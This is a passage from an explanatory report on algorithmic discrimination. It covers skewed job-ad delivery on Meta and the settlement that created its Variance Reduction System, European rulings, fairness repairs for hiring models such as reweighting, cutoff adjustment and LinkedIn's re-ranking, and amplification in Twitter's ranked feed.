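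The researchers also tried asking Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, instead of to the people most likely to respond. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing a different objective, but cannot rely on that to remove it. The remaining gaps also weaken the defense that the platform is only giving advertisers the responses they asked for.

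The experiment does not rule out the possibility that women are more likely than men to click on an ad for a job at a jeweler, even if both could do the work. But if the software shows ads for each job to the kind of people who already do it, the workforce will be slow to change, much as it is when a hiring program trained on past employees favors people like them.

### Why limits on targeting did not end the skew

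The first reforms limited how advertisers could choose their audiences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that they could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook settled several lawsuits in 2019 by agreeing to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or ZIP code. It also blocked other targeting options that appeared to relate to protected groups.

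These limits prevent an employer from excluding women on purpose, but they only affect who is eligible to see the ad, which is settled before the auction. Ali and colleagues had found large skews without using any discriminatory targeting, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found them again about two years after the settlement.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery: the platform's predictions of relevance, the higher price of reaching some groups, and real differences in how often groups respond to an ad. Limits on targeting remove none of them. The third is the hardest to argue with. If men really click 1.0% of the time and women 0.8%, then 1,000 showings to men produce 10 clicks, while 1,000 split equally between men and women produce 9. Even a platform with perfect predictions would lose some clicks by showing the ad equally. That loss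 may not matter to an employer, since the people most likely to click on a job ad are not necessarily the best at the job.

The platform no longer lets job advertisers target by sex, so an employer that finds its ad is reaching few women cannot correct this by buying a second campaign aimed at women.

### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The US government challenged the platform's own role under housing law. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads. The Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day, June 21, 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022).

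The more important term of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to change how it delivered ads. Meta had to build a "Variance Reduction System" that would make the people who saw an ad more similar, as a group, to the people eligible to see it. The agreement covered only housing ads, but Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, though it had no legal obligation to do so.

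The system first works out a baseline. It takes the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and calculates what share of all those ad showings went to each group. Frequent users therefore count for more. Once the ad is running, the system calculates each group's share of its showings and compares them with the baseline:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|

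Suppose women have a baseline share of 50% but receive 30% of an ad's showings. The variance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20), or 0.20, so a fifth of the showings would have to move from men to women to match the baseline.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and uses their surname and ZIP code to estimate their race as Black, Hispanic, white or other. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids. The software that does this receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person about to see an ad, but not that person's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the imbalance.

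In the auction example, bidding 15% more for women would raise the value of a showing from 1.6 to 1.84 cents, enough to beat the rival ad at 1.8 cents. Bidding 15% less for men would reduce the value from 2.0 to 1.7 cents, so the job ad would start losing auctions for men. Either change reduces the imbalance, but only raising the bid for women shows the job to more people.

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on targets. They specified what share of housing ads must have a variance of no more than 10%, and what share no more than 5%. Meta proposed and paid a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check the results every four months, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing ads from May to August 2024:

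| Maximum variance | Target, ads with at least 300 showings | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though about one in seven of the more widely shown ads still had a variance above 10% for race. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and tested Meta's method on invented data. These steps would reveal a mistake in the calculations, but Guidehouse could not independently check the totals.

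The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026, and the agreement did not require Meta to keep the system after that. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their study that week, described the system as still in use. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have extended the agreement or to have announced since then whether the system would continue. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the summer of 2024.

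### Independent tests of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues examined the terms of the settlement and the system, and found that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see an ad. The targets count showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero for sex.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand showings or a million, so Meta could in theory meet them while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. To see how much this might matter, the researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion showings. The largest 19% of the ads, the share that is allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, accounted for 79% of the showings. The researchers had no evidence that Meta had used either loophole.

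To test the system, they ran 36 pairs of identical ads. They labeled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabeled. The ads were for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad without the label. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

The system greatly reduced racial skew. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of those. The skew by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. This may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were, but it does not explain why delivery changed so much when the system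 was on.

On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system switched on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The hair product ad normally went mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of this ad when the system was on, including the group the system was supposed to help, so Meta had reduced the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

The result for job ads was worse. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not much below the 60% to 65% they found without the system. The test used only one ad, which did not advertise a job, on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a much weaker correction to job and credit ads, for which no court required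 one.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of splitting the budget. Instead of one $20 campaign with Meta's system switched on, they ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group for the same money. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. But the result shows that much of the extra cost was avoidable and came from how Meta built its system. Since job advertisers may not target by sex, Meta would have to split the budget for them.

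Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign with a US state agency that offered advice and grants to small businesses. The agency wanted its Google ads to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024 they went disproportionately to users whom Google had labeled male. Google labels some users "unknown" and does not let advertisers target them directly, so a simple split between men and women would have left them out. Corpus and Koenecke cite research indicating that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. They therefore designed a split that included unknown users and ran it in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only men and women, though more than ignoring sex.

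### European decisions on job ads

In Europe, the main cases were about jobs from the start. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real jobs in several countries, including the Netherlands, France, India and South Africa. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women.

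Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact.

Global Witness had not compared similar jobs, so its results could partly reflect differences in qualifications or interest. The Institute still treated them as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two groups. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and did not. An outside group could therefore win without seeing the algorithm, because Meta, which had the data, had to explain the skew. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to check how far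 its algorithm reinforced stereotypes and to counteract them.

Meta had earlier said that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender and that it was working with experts on algorithmic fairness. The first claim is true, but the complaint was about what Facebook's own software did with the ads after advertisers placed them.

The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, after a complaint from Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treated users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the watchdog gave Meta three months to make the display of job ads non-discriminatory.

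Meta rejected the decision in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The three months ran out in January 2026. Since then, neither side appears to have announced a settlement or a change to the algorithm, and there seems to have been no further ruling on the French complaint.

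## Technical repairs to scoring and ranking models, from 2016

A developer who finds bias in a scoring model can change the training data, change how the model is trained, or correct the scores and rankings afterwards. By 2016, computer scientists had proposed methods for each. All of these methods need a record of which group each person belongs to, at least while the developer is building the system.

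### Reweighting the training data

The simplest repair changes how much each past case counts. Each record gets a weight based on the applicant's group and result:

weight = (share of applicants in that group × share of applicants with that result) / share of applicants with both

The top line is how common the combination would be if hiring were unrelated to group, and the bottom line is how common it actually was.

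The employer described earlier had equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. Its recruiters hired 30% of group A and 15% of group B, or 22.5% overall. If group had made no difference, hired members of group A would have made up 0.5 × 0.225, or 11.25%, of all applicants. They made up 15%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.1125 / 0.15, or 0.75. Hired members of group B get a weight of 1.5. Rejected applicants get about 1.11 in group A and 0.91 in group B.

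In that example, a school sport was a proxy for group A, and the recruiters had hired 27% of applicants who played it and 18% of the rest. After weighting, both rates are 22.5%, so the records give a model trained on them no basis for favoring the sport. The developer didn't need to know that the sport was a proxy.

Weighting works this well only because the recruiters had ignored the sport within each group. If they had also preferred athletes regardless of group, the sport would still predict hiring after weighting, and group A would still benefit. Weighting also corrects for the whole gap between the groups, as if prejudice had caused all of it. If group B's applicants really had less relevant experience, weighting would weaken a useful signal too.

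### Constraints and adversaries during training

Ordinary training searches for the model that makes the fewest errors. A developer can add a constraint that limits the search to models whose selection rates for two groups differ by no more than, say, two percentage points.

Another approach, the subject of *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), trains a second model as an opponent. This adversary tries to guess each applicant's group from the hiring model's output. In a simple version, training repeats four steps:

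1. The hiring model scores a batch of past applicants.
2. The adversary guesses each applicant's group from the score.
3. The training software adjusts the adversary so that it guesses better.
4. The software adjusts the hiring model to reduce (prediction error − λ × adversary's error).

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to hide the group. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. At higher values, training also rewards the hiring model for producing scores that give the adversary little information about the group.

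The developer can also let the adversary see whether each applicant was qualified. The hiring model then has to hide only the differences that qualifications don't explain. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two aims on five standard tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, and found that the choice between them matters a great deal.

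On Dutch census data, hiding the group completely cut the gap in selection rates from 30 percentage points to 1, but made the model much worse at distinguishing positive from negative cases. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.90 to 0.71 (0.5 is random guessing). The gap between the groups' error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Hiding the group only among people with the same true outcome kept the AUROC at 0.89 and the error gap at 0.03, but left selection rates 27 points apart.

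The damage depends on how much the groups really differ, and in some tests the researchers had widened that difference by deleting positive cases from one group. They also found that most well-known methods failed to remove the group information they were supposed to, so some earlier successes may have come from methods that only partly worked.

### Adjusting cutoffs afterwards

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) changed how the decision-maker uses a model's scores, without changing the model. They proposed two criteria, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of passing whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires that unqualified people in different groups have the same chance of passing as each other.

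Suppose a screen has a cutoff of 70 and produces these results:

| | Group A, cutoff 70 | Group B, cutoff 70 | Group B, cutoff 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 20% | 15% | 30% |

Lowering group B's cutoff to 62 achieves equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because unqualified applicants now pass more often in group B than in group A. The scores are less accurate for group B, and no single cutoff can fix this.

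Without a better model, the employer can equalize both rows only by making decisions about group A less accurate. It could pick one in six of group A's applicants at random, ignore their scores and pass 80% of them by lottery. Qualified members of group A would still pass 80% of the time. Unqualified members would pass 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 80%, or 30% of the time, which matches group B. Most employers would be reluctant to explain this lottery to an applicant, but it shows that the criterion requires decisions about everyone to be as inaccurate as those about the group the model predicts least accurately.

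Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to test how much profit fairness rules would cost a hypothetical lender that profits only if at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but it made qualifying much harder for Black people who would have repaid than for white people who would have. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%.

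The argument for accepting such a cost is that it gives the lender an incentive to buy better data. Under a single cutoff, the people whom the scores describe badly bear the harm from errors, while under equal opportunity the lender does. Hardt and colleagues recommended trying better data first and adjusting the cutoffs only when that was no longer possible.

Their method also needs a reliable record of who was qualified. A lender at least finds out which of its borrowers repaid, while an employer often has only managers' opinions of the people it hired.

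### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute about such criteria concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot be equal across groups on both measures. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

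The reason is an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a hiring screen, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those who pass who are qualified.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the screen rejects.
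- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes.

If a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups, but the share of qualified people (p) differs, its false positive rate (FPR) must differ too, because FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people the model selects are qualified, and it rejects 20% of those who are qualified. If 50% of a group is qualified, the model selects 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, of its unqualified members. If 25% is qualified, it selects 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 7%, of them.

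Suppose group A has 200 applicants and group B has 400, with 100 qualified people in each group. In both groups, the screen passes 80 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants. Those 20 come from 100 unqualified applicants in group A and from 300 in group B.

An employer that wants some other kind of equality can change how it treats group B, but each choice gives something up:

| | Selection rate | Unqualified applicants who pass | Passing applicants who are qualified |
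|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, equal PPV and FNR | 25% | 7% | 80% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 50% | at least 33% | at most 50% |

The impact ratios for group B are 0.50, 0.70 and 1. A screen can therefore meet a reasonable definition of fairness and still fall far below the four-fifths threshold.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Scores should match outcomes within each group, so that 70% of people given a 70% chance turn out positive. The average score of positive cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of negative cases. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the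 same base rate. A similar limit applies even if the conditions need only hold approximately. The theorem applies equally to human judges and recruiters, so it gives no reason to prefer them to software.

In hiring, though, the base rates may reflect managers' prejudice. If they do, the arithmetic is unchanged, but a model that is equally accurate for both groups predicts managers' biased opinions equally well for both.

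The theorems also assume that people behave the same way whatever decision rule is used. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and concludes that changing the stakes of the decision can remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV. The result is theoretical, and employers have limited power to change what a job is worth to an applicant.

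### LinkedIn's re-ranking of recruiter searches

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for people to contact about a job. In 2018 the company tested a correction that reorders the results using candidates' sex. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) called it the first large-scale system of its kind in hiring.

For each search, LinkedIn finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and uses the shares of men and women among them as targets for the ranking. The software then fills the list from the top. Among the first k people, a group with target share p should have at least k × p members, rounded down, and at most k × p, rounded up. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software adds that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum.

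Suppose 40% of the candidates who meet the criteria are women. The best men have scores of 95, 93, 92 and 90, and the best women 91 and 85. Sorting by score alone would put one woman in the top five, in fourth place. Under LinkedIn's method, the men with 95 and 93 take the first two places. At position 3 the minimum number of women is 3 × 0.4, rounded down to 1, so the woman with 91 comes next. The man with 92 is fourth. At position 5 the minimum rises to 2, so the woman with 85 takes the place ahead of the man with 90.

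The test ran for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, a random half of whom saw the corrected rankings. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the less well represented sex typically had about 77% of its target share before the correction and about 99% after it.

The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the correction to all Recruiter users worldwide.

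This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a randomized test on a working product. But LinkedIn counted messages without tracking whether they led to jobs, and the overall totals cannot show whether more women heard from recruiters. The correction also leaves the recruiter's criteria unchanged. If a recruiter searches only for graduates of a few universities, the ranking will reflect the mix of men and women among those graduates.

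Geyik and colleagues corrected the ranking at the end partly for practical reasons. The same component works with any model, and the business rules that LinkedIn applies after scoring could undo an earlier correction. In their experience, this was also easier than removing bias from the data or the training, because other information kept revealing the protected trait.

### HireVue's removal of facial analysis

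HireVue, the video interview company, made a cruder repair by removing its analysis of facial movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. HireVue (2021) said software had become so much better at analyzing language that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". In Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), its chief executive said the feature added some value but "wasn't worth the concern".

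Removing an input that adds almost nothing to accuracy also removes any bias it introduced, with little loss of accuracy. Facial movement was a good candidate for removal. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM, the association for human resources staff, that expressions vary with culture, context and disability.

HireVue's announcement included no impact ratios from before or after the change, so it is unknown how much bias the change removed. The company did publish an outside audit, which found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but the audit covered only one type of assessment, for people early in their careers. HireVue also continued to analyze speech, with pauses and tone as small factors in the scores, and was reviewing them for bias. Its chief data scientist told Wired that the company checked for differences by sex, race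 and age, but acknowledged that it would be harder to know whether something like a stutter affected the result.

### Trying less familiar applicants

All these repairs work with what the employer already knows. Li and colleagues tested a model that tries to find out more. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company, dating from 2016 to 2019. They trained a standard model on the first two years to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. Then they built a second model that gives extra credit to applicants it knows less about:

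score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

bonus = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's details written as a list of numbers, x̄ is the average applicant, and V is a matrix that records how much each detail varies in the training data. The bonus is largest for people who are unusual in ways the data rarely cover. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%, but one has a bonus of 1 point and the other 5. Their scores are about 12% and 20%, so the less familiar applicant gets the interview. The company sees how that person does and updates the model, which shrinks the bonus for similar applicants.

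About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The researchers compared whom each method would interview in 2018 and 2019:

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models would have roughly tripled the hiring rate, but the standard model would have more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants. Both would also have interviewed more women than the recruiters did. A standard model with quotas matching the applicant pool did no better than the recruiters, with a hiring rate of about 10%. The researchers attribute this to people applying continuously, which means a quota forces the employer to take a fixed number from each small batch, even a weak one.

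The hiring rates for the models are estimates, since the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances from similar people who had been interviewed. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses in the uninterviewed applicants that are missing from the data. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight.

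The study does not show that the people chosen would have been better workers. It had performance ratings for only a few hundred people, and "hired" reflects interviewers' opinions, including any bias in them. Not every minority group would have gained. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool but 43% of the exploring model's choices. Their selection rate was less than half that of Black applicants, so the model would have failed the four-fifths rule.

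### Searching for less discriminatory models

A developer can often reduce disparity without a fairness formula, because many models are about equally accurate. Suppose two screening models each wrongly reject 20 qualified applicants. One rejects 4 from group A and 16 from group B, while the other rejects 10 from each. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model.

Emily Black and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have to search for less discriminatory models. Finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but with some effort developers can almost certainly find one that is less discriminatory than the one they started with and just as accurate, unless they already have the best one by luck.

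To search, the developer trains many versions of the model with different inputs, settings and random starting points, and discards any that predict less well than the original. The developer then picks the remaining version with the highest impact ratio. The testing company pymetrics adjusted its models in a similar way before releasing them.

Some of the improvement may be luck, since the best of 500 models on one set of applicants will usually look a little worse on the next. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that developers usually compare models on their own training or test data. The chosen model should therefore be tested again on people it has never scored.

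This search fits the last step of a disparate impact case, when the plaintiff proposes an alternative practice, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. The paper also gives an example in which two equally accurate models make opposite predictions about the same person. When this happens, that person's rejection is partly arbitrary, which weakens any claim that the original model gave people what they deserved.

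### Is the repair itself disparate treatment?

The strongest legal objection is that a repair which treats people differently by group is also discrimination. Title VII bans separate cutoffs by race or sex in US hiring, so an American employer cannot use the method that Hardt and colleagues demonstrated on credit scores to correct a test for either. LinkedIn's re-ranking also uses sex to decide who comes next, although it orders people for recruiters to contact and does not score a test. The main version of the exploring model uses race and sex in both its predictions and its bonus.

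Defenders of these repairs have two replies, the first of which is moral. Hardt and colleagues accept that their adjustment can be a kind of affirmative action, but argue that it only moves the burden of the model's uncertainty from the applicant to the decision-maker.

The better reply for employers is that many repairs need group data only while the developer is building the model. A model chosen from 500 candidate models for its high impact ratio applies one rule to everyone without using race, so two people with the same résumé get the same score. Li and colleagues also ran their exploring model without race, ethnicity or sex. The Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the hiring rate declined only slightly.

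Critics can answer that the developer still picked the model because of its racial results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion test after seeing that few minority candidates would be promoted. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A search before anyone applies is therefore legally much safer than a correction after the results are known.

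### When applicants or jobs change

A repair that works on last year's applicants may fail on this year's. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens when the share of qualified people in a group changes but qualified people still look the same to the model, and so do unqualified people. Equal error rates then survive, because they describe how the model treats each kind of person. Equal selection rates and equal PPV generally do not. For each group,

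selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

A hypothetical screen passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If 50% of group A and 25% of group B are qualified, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.70. If group B's qualified share rises to 40%, its selection rate becomes 44% and the ratio 0.88. The employer now meets the four-fifths rule without having changed anything. A fall in group B's qualified share could just as easily put another employer below the threshold.

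Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new shares from current applicants, whose true quality nobody yet knows, and then resetting each group's cutoff. In their experiments on invented or partly invented data, this restored equal selection rates with little loss of accuracy. It would also conflict with the US ban on separate cutoffs in hiring. If only the mix of groups changes, the remedy is to reweight them, according to *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026).

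LinkedIn's method handles such changes better because it recalculates its targets for every search. The exploring model can also adapt. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected this improvement much sooner than the standard model, which had too little data because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers instead made a minority group's applicants weaker, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

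A change in the job is harder to handle. If a sales job moves from telephone calls to data analysis, the people who can do it will have different résumés, and the assumption behind Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee no longer holds. Even the error rates may then stop being equal, and the employer will not find out until it has seen how some of the new hires perform.

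## Unequal reach in feeds and content moderation, from 2019

When LinkedIn corrected its recruiter searches, it could compare the top of each list with everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. A social media feed has no such benchmark because nobody is entitled to a particular number of readers, so researchers have to decide how many people a group's posts should have reached before they can say the posts reached too few. They usually use the number who would have seen the posts in a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

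### How a feed ranks posts

X, called Twitter until 2023, has published more about its ranking software than other large platforms. Each time a user opens the main feed, the software does four things:

1. It gathers candidates. In 2023, according to Twitter, it picked about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers.
2. It predicts how likely this user is to like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on, and also how likely the user is to mute, block or report the author.
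3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.
4. It adjusts the scores, removes posts that break the rules and shows the posts with the highest scores.

X (2026) describes the same basic design for its current system, in which a model based on Grok, the company's large language model, makes the predictions from what the user has liked, shared and replied to.

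The weights X assigns to replies, reposts and likes are a business decision. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that in 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published a new list that gave a reply a weight of 5.0.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. The chances for post B are 20%, 4% and 0.2%. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 and B scores 0.167, so A ranks higher. If only the reply weight drops to 5.0, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.15, so B ranks higher. If one group's posts tend to start conversations and another's tend to collect likes, the same change would move readers from the first group to the second, even if nobody at the company had thought about either group.

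### Where unequal reach can come from

Readers' habits are one source of unequal reach. If people reply less often to women, the software will learn to predict fewer replies to women's posts and show those posts to fewer people. As in ad delivery, past responses can serve as a proxy for sex.

Unequal reach also comes from who follows whom. People tend to follow others like themselves, so members of a small group often start with a small audience. Ranking rules can make this worse. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that X multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, and raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and reader follow each other. Both rules favor people who are already well connected. Another rule in the code can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers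 to around 15th place in a feed, which gives the software a chance to learn how readers respond. The bonus for unfamiliar applicants in the hiring model that Li, Raymond and Bergman tested works in much the same way.

Companies also favor some users on purpose. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this did not mean two to four times as many readers. A higher score brings a post more readers, and their responses change later predictions, so the effect differs from post to post.

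In each case, the author sees the same low number of views. Platforms may also quietly demote a post that comes close to breaking a rule. Reading the code doesn't reveal the cause, as Narayanan pointed out, because the predictions come from models trained on private data, and Twitter could not release either without violating users' privacy. X has released more code since, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found the January 2026 version of little use for understanding how X works. The August release added the weights, according to Slashdot. Narayanan hoped that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act would help.

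### Twitter's randomized control group

The best evidence of unequal reach concerns political parties, although political opinion is not a protected trait under the US employment laws described earlier. Politicians' affiliations are public, and Twitter was already running a suitable experiment. When it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of users worldwide to keep the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter.

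They measured how much the ranked feed increased the reach of a set of posts:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the posts / share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

Zero means equal reach, and 100% means the ranked feed doubled reach. A post counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second.

The researchers applied this to posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. The ranked feed increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than the largest mainstream party of the left. Germany showed no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals.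 In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

Being in government did not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less from the software than moderate parties in the same country.

When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share readers. For example, if two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10% of users in the chronological feed and 20% in the ranked feed, each politician's amplification is 100%. In the first party, the same 10% of users follow both politicians, but the ranked feed shows them to separate audiences. The party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, an amplification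 of 300%. In the second party, the audiences are separate in both feeds, so reach rises from 20% to 40%, an amplification of 100%. Whether an audit finds bias can therefore depend on whether it measures individual politicians or whole parties.

Results for news articles were weaker and depended on which company classified the outlets. With AllSides ratings, articles from strongly right-leaning outlets gained slightly more than those from strongly left-leaning ones. With Ad Fontes ratings, articles from strongly left-leaning outlets gained much less than most others, and the rest differed little.

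The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because users with the chronological feed still saw posts that other people had found through the ranked one. It also doesn't show the cause. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties may use the platform differently, so the software could have promoted a style of posting more common on the right.

### Later experiments on X and other platforms

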